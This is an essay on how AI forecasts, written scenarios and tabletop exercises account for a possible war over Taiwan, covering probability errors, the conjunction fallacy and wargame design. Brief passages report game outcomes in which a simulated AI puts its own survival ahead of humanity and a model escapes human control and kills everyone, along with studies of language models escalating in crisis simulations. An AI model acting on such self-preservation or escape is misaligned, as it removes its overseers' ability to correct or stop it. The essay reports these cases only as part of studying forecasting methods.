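Treating linked events as independent is another common error. Suppose war and depression each have a 20 percent chance of derailing AI. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 64 percent. If half of the depressions happen in futures that also have a derailing war, the chance rises to 70 percent. Sanders thought the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent. That seems doubtful, since the Depression helped bring Hitler to power and troop movements helped spread the 1918 influenza. He also said each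 estimate assumed the other disasters had not happened. Multiplying the estimates would then be valid if he and Allyn-Feuer managed to apply that assumption consistently.

War can also be linked to AI progress. Suppose progress is fast in half of all futures and slow in the rest, and the chance of AGI by 2030 without a war is 80 percent in the fast futures and 20 percent in the slow ones. The risk of war is 30 percent when progress is fast and 6 percent when it is slow, and war halves the chance of AGI. The correct overall chance of AGI by 2030 is then 44 percent. Using the averages, an 18 percent risk of war and a 50 percent chance of AGI without one, gives 45.5 percent. The gap is small here but grows with the share of wars that AI causes. Forecasters can find such links by asking whether news of one event would change their estimate of the other. If it would, the model should first draw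 the shared cause, such as the speed of AI progress, and then the events.

A war can delay AGI only if it comes first, but some forecasts don't account for this. At a 5 percent hazard, the chance of a war by the end of 2032 is 26 percent, but the chance of a war that comes before AGI is only 18 percent. Applying the three-year delay to every war would put the average delay at nine and a half months, when it should be under seven. A forecaster can test for this error by moving all the risk of war to 2032, which should return the chances of AGI by earlier dates to their no-war values.

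Critics also questioned the order of events in the 2043 estimate. If the five technical steps have only a 1 percent chance of succeeding by 2043, any success will probably come just before the deadline, leaving almost no time for a war to derail anything afterwards. Sanders answered that the derailments come before transformative AGI, not after it. The first five steps give the chance of success if nothing derails AI, and the rest give the chance that nothing does. This reading is coherent, but the table of steps doesn't make clear that the first five assume no derailment.

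The last error is using one delay for every war. Suppose half of wars delay AGI by one year, 40 percent by three years, and 10 percent by 15 years, perhaps because those wars become nuclear. The average delay is 3.2 years, but at a 5 percent hazard the median arrival date moves back by less than six months, compared with eight months if every war causes a three-year delay. Using a single delay overstates the effect of a typical war and leaves out the worst ones. The error is easy to see in a simulation, because AGI arrives exactly three years late in every run where a war comes first.

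### Whether shocks mostly slow progress

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that shocks slow AI progress more than they speed it up. There is good reason to expect this, because AI development needs chips, electricity, money and skilled people at the same time. Losing any one can hold up everything, while a sudden increase in one helps only until another runs short. If Harms is right, forecasts that leave out shocks will tend to be too early.

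When people list shocks, they tend to think of wars, pandemics and depressions, nearly all of which are bad for progress. The success of ChatGPT in 2022 was also a shock, and it brought much more investment into AI. Forecasters rarely count that success as a shock because it is now part of the trend.

One critic of the 2043 estimate added three events that could put AI back on course after it had fallen behind: an international race, breakthroughs from an expensive superhuman AI, and an economic boom that brought far more money into the field. Giving each event a 5 percent chance of doing so raises the estimate from 0.4 percent to more than 14 percent. Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable and would produce much higher numbers. But 5 percent each seems generous, because in the original estimate, many of the futures that miss the deadline miss it by decades. At 1 percent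 each, the estimate is about 3 percent.

These results don't refute Harms. When a forecast starts near zero, almost any added uncertainty raises it, because it has little room to fall. A forecast near 50 percent can rise or fall, so the balance between harmful and helpful shocks matters much more.

On balance, a war over Taiwan would fairly clearly delay AGI. Suppose one such war in five speeds up AGI by a year, through emergency spending or a national project, and the others delay it by three years. The median in the worked example then moves six months later instead of eight. To keep the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 50 percent, nearly four wars in five would have to speed it up, which is hard to believe when such a war would cut off most new AI chips.

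## Writing wars and political change into a scenario

A scenario writer has to decide whether a war happens. The obvious rule is to pick the likeliest event at every step, which produces a modal path. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, explained what is wrong with this rule in a podcast episode, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If a drastic event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, then in any given month it probably won't happen, so the writer leaves it out every time. Yet the chance of at least one such event in 24 months is

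1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52

or 52 percent. The uneventful story is still the likeliest single story, at 48 percent. A story in which the event happens in the ninth month and at no other time has a chance of only 1.5 percent. But there are many such stories, and together they are more likely than the uneventful one. A writer who began by asking whether anything drastic would happen in the two years would answer yes, and would then have to pick a month.

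Leaving out one particular war may be the right choice, but leaving out every possible shock for the same reason is a problem. If a war over Taiwan has a 5 percent chance each year, a five-year scenario without one will be right about that war 77 percent of the time. But if six unrelated events each have a 5 percent yearly chance, at least one will happen within five years 79 percent of the time, and a writer who considers them one at a time will omit all six.

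Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contained too few drastic events. His team tried to keep the story from being too normal, but never worked out exactly how much disruption to include.

### Four remedies

A writer can use chance to decide which events interrupt the story. They list the possible events, give each a monthly probability, and draw a random number from 1 to 100 for each event every month. If an event has a 3 percent chance, a 1, 2 or 3 means it happens, and the writer has to continue from there. The probabilities should change with the story, since the theft of an AI model, for example, might make war more likely in the following months. Lifland says his team perhaps should have sampled more such events, but he also says that any particular event is very unlikely, so including it gives critics an easy target.

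A single draw isn't enough, because the two-year story in the example would still have a 48 percent chance of being uneventful. A writer who redraws until the result looks sensible is choosing the plot again. Ten short outlines would be fairer, since about five would contain a drastic event. They needn't take long to write. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) says even a one-page scenario is better than nothing.

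A branching scenario follows more than one outcome of an important decision. *AI 2027* does this once, at the vote on whether to slow down. Lifland says the team wanted to show what success might look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. The team tried to write a good ending in which solving the safety problem took much longer than two or three months, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that would make such a long slowdown realistic.

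Branches also let a writer make war depend on how AI develops. In one branch of the forum post *a 2032 takeoff story*, AI improves slowly enough that American sabotage of Chinese projects sets off about a year of attacks by both sides. The attacks escalate into a war of drones and robots, which China wins because its industry grows faster.

The main difficulty with branching a scenario is the amount of writing. Three yes-or-no branches can produce eight endings, and ten can produce 1,024. Writers therefore branch only a few times, usually at decisions by their main characters, so a war with causes outside the story may never get a branch. Branches are also hard to add late. Lifland recalls that moving the AI takeoff in *AI 2027* by a year, or making it twice as slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes when they finished their numerical forecasts.

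Another remedy is to write several contrasting scenarios without presenting any of them as the most likely. Readers are less likely to mistake one scenario for a prediction, but they may assume that all of them are equally probable. The writers also have to choose which variables to change, and a war that doesn't fit those variables won't appear in any scenario.

The easiest remedy is to tell one story and list the shocks it omits, with a probability and an effect for each. An entry might read "invasion of Taiwan: 5 percent a year from 2027, delays later events by one to two and a half years". A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* asked only for a list of the political assumptions behind the scenario.

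Such a list works for events that would delay the plot without changing it, but not for an event that would undo it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario treats Taiwan as a peripheral complication when it is part of the central problem. If he is right, a note about Taiwan at the end couldn't fix a story about a lasting deal between the United States and China. Many readers will also skip the list. Even so, a writer with time for only one long scenario should probably start with a list, then add a one-page branch for whichever omitted shock would change the ending most.

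### Why detail persuades

Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to be true as a whole. The chance that two events both happen is never higher than the chance that one of them happens. People, including professional forecasters, often judge the combination to be more likely.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in "Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning" (1983) that adding an event to a scenario can make it seem more likely. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric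 mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events together. The second estimate was over three times the first, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are. If an invasion of Poland had a 1 percent chance, and a break in diplomatic relations would follow 40 percent of the time, the chance of both would be 0.4 percent. A forecaster who is thinking of the 40 percent will tend to guess too high. This bias was weaker for a more familiar event. Forecasters at the congress gave a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption a 0.22 percent chance, and the same fall accompanied by a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36 percent chance.

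Each forecaster answered only one version of the Poland question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Part of the difference between the two groups may be reasonable. Reading about Poland could have reminded people of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked. In that case, the higher number may have been the better estimate of the chance of a break, and the other group's estimate was too low because nobody had suggested a cause to them. Scenario writers have to worry about both errors, because readers will probably overestimate the chance of a war that a story describes vividly and underestimate the chance of one that it leaves out.

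Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge probabilities from scenarios rate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps above an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. This bias makes the modal path more misleading, because each step of a peaceful story seems likely while each war, coup or election that could interrupt it seems far-fetched.

*Burdensome Details*, an essay on these experiments, applies the result to futurists who write long and plausible histories of the future. It warns that learning to spot the error in a direct comparison isn't enough to stop people making it. The AI Futures Project notes a related effect on writers, who tend to find a future they have imagined in painstaking detail more likely than futures they haven't written about.

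Asking for counts instead of percentages seems to reduce this error. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the second group a higher figure, even though everyone in it also belongs to the first. When the researchers asked other students how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 percent made the mistake, as did 11 percent of those who had also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

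A scenario writer could use the same method in a note beside the text, such as "China has invaded Taiwan by this point in about 20 of 100 futures". Odds read badly inside the story itself, as in the AI Futures Project's example, "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI".

### A war that ends too soon

In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China invades Taiwan in late 2026. The scenario keeps most of *AI 2027*'s technical assumptions but changes the politics, which makes the two stories easy to compare. Its writer offers it as a semi-plausible alternative to *AI 2027*, not as the most likely future.

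The story gives both governments believable reasons for their actions. A trade war in 2025 grows into a depression and leaves the United States with few Taiwanese chips, so by the time of the invasion many American politicians see little reason to defend the island. China is also short of chips and falling behind. After the war, the American president limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use for itself, because other industries need them and the public has turned against AI. China has no such limit and pools its resources. Both countries begin building enormous chip factories, which will take more than four years to finish.

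The war in this scenario follows a depression and leads to new regulation, so we can't tell how much of the slowdown comes from the lost chips. A more serious weakness is that the story stops at the end of 2027. Someone whose group had invited people to write scenarios replied that this was the best they had received so far, but that it didn't meet their standard, mainly because it ended too soon. They accepted that a chip shortage could prevent AGI in 2027 and asked what would happen in 2028 and 2029.

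The writer says at the start that superhuman AI doesn't arrive before the end of the decade, but the events of the story could also fit an earlier arrival. The new factories wouldn't open until about 2031, which supports the writer's claim. But in early 2027 DeepCent already has a model that is somewhat better than its best human researcher and makes research three times as fast. Researchers in the story think efficiency could still rise about a hundredfold. The cost of compute halves in 2027. If it continued to halve every year, the same money would buy eight times as much compute by the end of 2030, before any new factory opened. The writer would have to say whether that was enough for superhuman AI.

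The answer could also change the story's moral. The story ends with cautious hope that world leaders will agree to limit new chip factories until researchers have made AI safe. Another commenter imagined a different sequel, in which the loss of Taiwan leaves the American and Chinese projects so evenly matched that neither can risk slowing down, and both have similarly unsafe models by 2030.

### War in a set of scenarios

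The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) covers political uncertainty with five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off, each with two endings. To build them, CFG began with 25 factors that could affect important decisions about AI, kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether the United States and China have both launched huge projects to win an AI race. Another is whether they and at least 18 other countries or regions have agreed to binding limits on AI development.

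Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team threw out combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It then revised the drafts with the help of 20 experts from outside the AI industry.

The loss of Taiwan's chips was one of the original 25 factors but not one of the final nine. CFG treated it as an earlier cause that would act through other factors, for example by slowing the growth of compute or making an arms race more likely. This sensibly avoids counting the same effect twice, but it leaves little room for a war unrelated to AI. Plateau, for example, has a trade war but no invasion, so the scenarios don't show how an invasion would affect AI that was already improving slowly.

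In "Arms race", China's president fears by 2028 that the United States will have superhuman AI before 2029. He proposes that both countries pause military AI and links the offer to Taiwan, but the United States refuses because nobody could verify the pause. In the ending called "Hot war", Chinese troops invade Taiwan a month later. American and Chinese forces have automated much of their command, so they retaliate within seconds. China bombs American data centres and the United States bombs Chinese ones. The story ends with the United States warning that it will treat another such attack as a nuclear first strike.

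In the other ending, "Multipolar world", China blockades Taiwan and threatens to use nuclear weapons. The United States makes concessions, and an uneasy truce follows under international monitoring. CFG first assumed that the arms race would end in acute conflict, but added a lasting standoff after hearing from its experts. The standoff continues to late 2029, while "Hot war" ends in mid-2028. In CFG's accompanying estimates for "Hot war", compute grows more slowly and progress in automating AI research halts abruptly, but the story doesn't explain how either country recovers.

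CFG decided against giving the scenarios probabilities because it wanted policymakers to take every possibility seriously. This is reasonable for an official who wants to test a policy against all ten endings, but less helpful to someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for each. One of the ten endings is a full-scale war, but that share is not a probability, and neither is the share of tabletop games that end in war. Readers who need probabilities have to estimate them themselves.

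The British Government Office for Science made similar choices in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Its five scenarios combine six uncertainties, including whether competition over AI worsens conflict, and the report treats their likelihood as outside its scope. The future could mix several scenarios, so a reader couldn't simply divide 100 percent probability among the five. The office also rates each uncertainty on a five-point scale. A low score for global cooperation means that relations are bad, but it doesn't show whether or when a war has started.

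### A checklist

These four questions apply to any scenario that includes a war:

1. Why does the war start? The AI Futures Project suggests checking whether each government in a story is doing what best serves its interests. One reader objected that leaders such as Trump often act on ego or whim. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog accepted that a plan could rely on a leader behaving irrationally, as long as its writers argued that he probably would. Scenario writers should meet the same standard when a leader starts a war against his country's interests.

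2. Why does it start then? A reader can move the war by a year and see whether the ending changes. In "Hot war" it probably would, because by the summer of 2029 the United States might already have superhuman AI. When the date matters this much, the writer should give a reason for it or add a second branch.

3. What does the war do to each side? The story should follow chips, government control and safety work in both countries. If only one country loses its supply of Taiwanese chips, the writer needs to explain how the other keeps getting them.

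4. What happens after the war? The story should continue until AGI arrives, or at least give a range of dates for it. It should also say who rebuilds the chip factories, how long that takes and which country then leads. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* gives the time needed to rebuild but no date for superhuman AI, and "Hot war" gives neither.

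## Running tabletop exercises that include war

In a tabletop exercise, players rather than a scenario writer decide what each government does, and they sometimes do things the organisers hadn't thought of. But the organisers choose the players, the opening crisis and the rules, and these choices can make war almost certain or nearly impossible before play begins.

### Setting up the game

Organisers should first write down the question they want to answer, because it determines when the game has to begin. If they want to know what American AI companies would do with their remaining chips during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the game should open with the blockade in place. Such a game can't show how likely a blockade is, because it assumes one. To explore what might lead Beijing to order a blockade, organisers have to start the game months earlier and give the China team options besides a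 blockade.

The Schar Strategic Gaming Project's *Crisis Simulation* describes a 2026 exercise of the first kind. Graduate students played the diplomatic, military and executive branches of Taiwan, Japan and the United States, while a separate team played China. The organisers planned for a Chinese quarantine to escalate to a direct attack on Taiwan, so the outbreak of war in the game is not evidence of how likely war is.

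The next step is to choose the roles. *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (Michaels and Williams, 2025) describes how 25 experts met at Syracuse University in August 2025 to plan an invasion of Taiwan from Beijing's side. Most had expected China to begin with a surprise strike on American forces, a common assumption in American wargames. According to *Why start a war with America when you might avoid one?*, the players soon decided that such a strike made little sense, because the United States might stay out if China left its forces alone. Great-power war therefore becomes less likely in an exercise when the China team has to pursue China's interests, not just provide an opponent. The experts weren't Chinese officials, so this is weak evidence about what Beijing would do.

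Organisers can also add people who would bear the economic costs of a war, such as a finance minister or the head of a company that depends on TSMC. Without them, few players have a reason to object to an attack. The players' goals matter too. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer's notes, describes a victory condition that encouraged players to hold back the AI and sabotage one another. The designer considered having no victory conditions but thought the game would be less satisfying. In an exercise meant to inform a forecast, it is probably better to give each player several conflicting goals, such as staying in power and avoiding a depression.

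Organisers then set the military balance and the state of AI. A China team will attack more readily if its briefing puts an invasion's chance of success at 80 percent rather than 40 percent. Real leaders have only estimates, so each team should get its own estimates, some of them wrong. A large American lead in rapidly improving AI also strengthens the motive for preventive war. If the game begins a few months before superintelligence, a team that is behind has little time to try anything slower than an attack.

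What players know about each other can also cause or prevent a war. If a board shows every team's AI level, no team can attack because it is wrong about who is ahead. Hiding the levels makes such mistakes possible and lets teams bluff. The facilitator can also reveal too much. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of *Intelligence Rising* in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China and the facilitator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. A real president's advisers might disagree about whether it had. The announcement could have made the American team more careful or led the Chinese team to consider invading.

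### Attacks, turns and the debrief

The rules for attacks can produce wars that no player chose. Suppose each cyberattack has a 10 percent chance of killing people and starting a war. In a game with six cyberattacks, this rule alone makes war 47 percent likely. With a 5 percent chance per attack, war would be 26 percent likely. Organisers usually have little evidence for choosing one number over the other, so they should run the game with both.

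The rules also have to cover how a war affects AI. If they leave the chip supply unchanged after an invasion of Taiwan, the attacking player loses nothing in the AI race and will attack too readily. A more realistic rule would cut new supplies to about a tenth for everyone who buys from Taiwan. In one run of the AI Futures Project's exercise, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute. This made Taiwan more important, because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of the remaining compute. Players could discover this only because the game tracked existing chips separately from new ones.

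Long turns leave little room for diplomacy. The first version of *Intelligence Rising* had two-year turns, according to the game's page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. A blockade could begin and end within one such turn, before anyone could negotiate. Organisers can switch to turns of a few days when fighting seems close. They should also decide in advance how many turns to play, because a 5 percent chance of war per turn becomes 19 percent over four turns and 34 percent over eight. But they shouldn't tell players which turn is the last, since people who know the game is about to end have less reason to avoid a disaster.

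In the debrief, organisers should question each player privately before the group talks. They can ask players why they acted as they did, what they thought their rivals intended and what they wished they had known. If the Chinese team meant a troop movement as a warning, and the American team took it for the start of an invasion, the organisers have found a misunderstanding that could also happen in reality. They should also record in writing whether a war came from a player's decision, a roll of the dice or a ruling by the facilitator.

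### Three exercises about AI

*Intelligence Rising* began in 2018 as free-form role play. Players could attempt anything, openly or in secret, and an expert facilitator described the results. The designers later wrote down each role's powers and resources, the available research, and how to resolve actions and generate random events. According to CSER's page, this made games more consistent and easier to run.

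Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study of 43 games draws on the experience of the people who ran them. It describes recurring patterns, such as AI races that destabilised relations between countries, but doesn't count how often war broke out. The 12 players in the Paris session included former officials and AI researchers. The chip ban brought the United States and China to the brink of war, but the game ended when a powerful model escaped human control and killed everyone. No team had paid for safety research, and the team that released the model didn't know whether it was safe.

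This ending came partly from the rules. TIME points out that the designers expect very powerful AI within a few years, think it is highly likely to be dangerous, and built both beliefs into the game. Assuming that AI is more dangerous could also make war look less common, because a game that stops when an AI kills everyone leaves out any war that would have begun later.

The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players in a four-hour session. At the start, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen the model and is running its own copy. The project chose this point because it considers the later parts of its scenario much less certain, and because it expects major governments to consider extreme moves from then on. This is a sensible point for studying extreme moves, but it starts the players in a crisis.

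Cyberattacks happen in every game. Invasions of Taiwan happen "sometimes", but the project doesn't say in how many of the 30 games or what led to them.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in one of these games. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI improved at the pace described in *AI 2027*. Other people played the American president, his chief of staff and the whole AI safety community. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and the result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Organisers could also roll dice for other unknowns, such as whether Taiwan's chip factories survive an invasion.

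Changing the starting assumptions can reverse the result. In one variant of the exercise, an unusually competent American government that was unusually worried about AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the Chinese government had those qualities, while the United States behaved much as people expect it to. China had too little leverage to get a pause, and the AIs won easily. A player in both games thought the American advantage in compute explained much of the difference. But people also disagree about how well China played, and two games aren't enough to tell whether it lost because of bad play or a weak position.

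In RAND's "Day After" exercises, the players act as a committee of senior American national security officials. RAND has run hundreds of these simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, but each published report covers only a few. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of one exercise. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

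Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues don't report a frequency of war. The format isn't suited to producing one, because the committee only recommends a course of action to the president and the exercise doesn't play out a Chinese response.

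Later reports use the same format for other crises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) cover four runs of the exercise in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) suggest better biological surveillance and closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. Such findings can help a government prepare, but they don't help a forecaster estimate the chance of war.

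### Repeating a game under different assumptions

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has a better method for finding out which assumptions matter. In its study of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan (reprinted by the Republic of Agora, 2023), CSIS based its combat rules on sources such as weapons data, including how many ballistic missiles it takes to cover an airport, and used the same rules in every game. It chose the most likely values for its main assumptions from interviews and published research, and played this base case three times. It then changed the assumptions in further games, for a total of 24. The invasion failed in most of them, with enormous losses on all sides, but it succeeded when Taiwan had to fight alone. The result of a war therefore depends heavily on whether the United States intervenes.

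All 24 games began with an invasion, so they can't be used to estimate how likely an invasion is. Three runs of the base case are also too few to measure how often something happens. An event with a 30 percent chance of happening in each game would be absent from all three about a third of the time.

CSIS later ran 15 games about the use of nuclear weapons in such a war. Cancian (2024) reports that the pressure to use them was greatest when the invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten the Communist Party's rule. American diplomacy dissuaded the Chinese teams much more effectively than nuclear threats did. Keay and Peters (2026), in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from an exercise at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They conclude that America's initial reluctance to risk escalation was counterproductive and led to its defeat in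 the conventional war. The CSIS finding deserves more weight because it is based on 15 games, while Heritage ran an initial exercise with nuclear escalation written into the scenario. CSIS also published a study of a blockade in 2025, based on 26 games.

| Exercise | Runs | How often war occurred | What led to it | AI progress included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising* | 43 | No count | In Paris, a chip ban raised the risk | Yes |
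| AI Futures Project exercise | More than 30 | Taiwan invaded "sometimes", world war "in a few cases" | Not published | Yes |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | 6 | Not measured: players only advise | Not applicable | Yes, set by the scenario |
| CSIS, invasion | 24 | Every game | The organisers' starting point | No |
| CSIS, nuclear weapons | 15 | Every game | The organisers' starting point | No |

None of the CSIS games included progress toward AGI, which was reasonable because they mostly cover the first weeks of a war, when new AI systems would make little difference. Designers of AI exercises can still borrow from them, for example by using the CSIS results to decide how an invasion turns out and then having the players deal with the loss of chips over the following years.

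They could also copy the method by changing one assumption at a time. Testing two speeds of AI progress and two levels of secrecy, with five games for each combination, would take 20 games. With ten players and four hours per game, that is 800 person-hours, which helps explain why nobody seems to have published such a study of an AI exercise.

### What ten wars in 40 games would mean

Suppose someone runs 40 games and ten end in war. Even if the games were a random sample of possible futures, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40 percent. But they aren't a random sample, and the overall figure depends on how many games of each kind the organisers run. Suppose nine of the wars came in the 20 games where the Chinese team could see how far ahead the United States was, and one came in the 20 where it couldn't. If the organisers had run 30 games of the first kind and ten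 of the second, they would have expected 14 wars, or 35 percent instead of 25.

The difference between the two groups is more useful. If visibility had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance less than one time in 100. So visibility matters in this game, which gives forecasters a reason to ask whether it matters in reality. How well the result applies to real governments depends on how closely the game's rules and players resemble them.

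Even a perfectly realistic game would forecast only what happens if its opening crisis occurs. If that crisis has a 10 percent chance of occurring and would lead to war a quarter of the time, it adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of war, not 25.

Games are better at finding things that forecasters have overlooked. The Syracuse players found a reason for China to leave American forces alone. Players in Two Moonshots realised that the government needed a way to check a company's claim to have built AGI, and to judge quickly whether being first would give a lasting advantage. A forecaster can turn these discoveries into new branches or questions. For instance, if a government that falls behind in a model can only attack or accept defeat, but players keep finding a third option, the model needs changing.

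Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said that the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so many times that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. He was praising the range of the games, though they had missed something important. He didn't mean that the players knew which of the many wars they had played would happen.

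### Players, facilitators and the absence of real costs

No published study seems to compare experts and novices in the same AI exercise. The closest evidence comes from survey experiments. In "Re-assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared how political elites and ordinary people responded to 162 experimental changes, and found that the two groups usually responded similarly. This suggests that students may be good enough for testing whether a change in the scenario makes war more likely, even if they go to war more or less often than officials would. But answering a survey is much simpler than managing a crisis for four hours, and students are less likely than officials to know what options a government has.

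Replacing people with AI systems changes the results too. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated Taiwan crisis in which people and an AI system each played the American National Security Council. The people kept raising the stakes and showed that they were willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by contrast, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested tended to escalate, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Organisers could use AI players as a cheap way to find rules that don't work, but these conflicting results are a good reason not to treat the players' choices as evidence of what governments would do.

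Facilitators can influence a game without meaning to. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, someone who had also played an AI Futures game wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, but the game master had time only for quick improvised rulings. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* wanted the AI Futures Project to publish its rules. This seems like a good idea because other groups could then run the exercise with their own facilitators and see whether Taiwan is still invaded as often.

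Controllers sometimes influence an exercise deliberately. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, the officer playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The controllers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. They defended this by saying that thousands of troops still had training to complete. This is a fair reason to restart a training exercise, but anyone using the result to predict a war would have needed to know about the first attack.

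The most common complaint is that players don't suffer the consequences of a war, so they may start one out of curiosity. "Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?" (Reid Pauly, 2018) provides some evidence against this. It studied American wargames from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and experts who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The lack of real consequences can also make players too peaceful. A leader who will lose power, and perhaps his life, if an invasion fails has a strong reason to gamble on escalation, while someone playing that leader can accept defeat without those losses.

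Designers mostly reply that they aren't trying to predict anything. Girven, who writes about the RAND series, says its goal is preparedness. *Intelligence Rising*'s designers admit that it is a flawed tool for prediction, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris game, told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how quickly things can go wrong. These are reasonable aims, but a game that conveys urgency can also distort its players' forecasts. Organisers can check by asking each player for the real-world chance of war before and after the game. If the average rises from 5 to 15 percent, the players should be able to name something they learned that justifies the change. If they can't, they are probably reacting to how vivid the game was.

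## Deciding whether war should be central

How much attention war deserves in an AI forecast depends mostly on how many years the forecast covers and whether its readers would act differently if they expected a war. A forecaster can leave war out and say so, estimate it separately, add a branch in which it happens, or build the whole forecast around it. The last option takes by far the most work and affects everything else in the forecast, so it needs the strongest justification.

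### The case for making war central

The most direct argument is that a war may come before AGI. Baram Sosis made it in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong on 1 January 2026. Sosis argues that China might well start a war over Taiwan before either government takes AGI seriously, though he doesn't claim that a war is likely. AI forecasters mostly assume that a war with China would be about AI. In one scenario that Sosis cites, China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, in response to US cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. Sosis asks forecasters to flag and estimate the risk of a war before AGI. He also wants new forecasts of AI progress during a war, because the existing discussions were more than two years old.

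The argument is stronger the later AGI arrives, and Sosis at first overstated how late *AI 2027*'s forecasters expected it. Sosis originally wrote that they expected takeoff, the period of very rapid AI progress, in the 2030s. Kokotajlo commented that this was a misleading conclusion to draw from his team's new model and linked to a graph of his and Lifland's forecasts. Sosis explained that the dates came from running the model with Lifland's settings, which produced an automated coder in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034. Sosis then changed the sentence to say that only some of the forecasters had median dates in the 2030s.

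Other people had also misread the model. Later that month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their medians had moved gradually. They also made Kokotajlo's settings the model's default to reduce the confusion.

Kokotajlo's objection was fair, but most of Sosis's argument still holds. Another commenter calculated that neither forecaster gave more than a 27 percent chance of an automated coder arriving by January 2028. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027 would therefore probably come before an automated coder on either forecast.

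Sosis's account of Beijing's motives is easier to dispute. Sosis suggests that Chinese leaders may want to act in the next few years, before slower growth and an ageing population weaken China relative to the United States. Ely Ratner, a former Pentagon official responsible for the region, by contrast describes Xi as being in "a wait-and-see mode" in The Marathon Initiative's *Ely Ratner Quoted in Semafor* (2026). He thinks Xi expects time to favour China as its power grows and America becomes less able and willing to intervene. If Ratner is right, an early war is less likely, but a growing American lead in AI could make Xi less patient by changing his belief that time is on his side.

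A second argument for making war central is that it could change who controls AI, and whether states can cooperate, even if it barely changes the date. One commenter on Sosis's post rewrote the plot of *AI 2027* so that an invasion of Taiwan leads the US government to combine its companies' compute early. When the government later discovers that its AI is misaligned, it has no more compute to add, so it can't build the lead it would need to slow down. The invasion has also made an agreement with Beijing far harder to reach. A forecast that reported only an eight-month shift in the median date would leave out these effects.

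It is hard to predict which way these effects would go. The United States would probably still have more compute than China two years into a war, in which case it would still have room to slow down. A confrontation can also lead to cooperation. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. That crisis ended without a war, though, so it is weak evidence of what would follow one. Uncertainty about the direction seems a better reason to write two short branches than to leave the subject out.

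The third argument is that military planners prepare for grave events without agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for harder cases often produces tools that also work in easier ones. Forecasters could therefore include a war without first settling whether its yearly chance is 2 or 10 percent.

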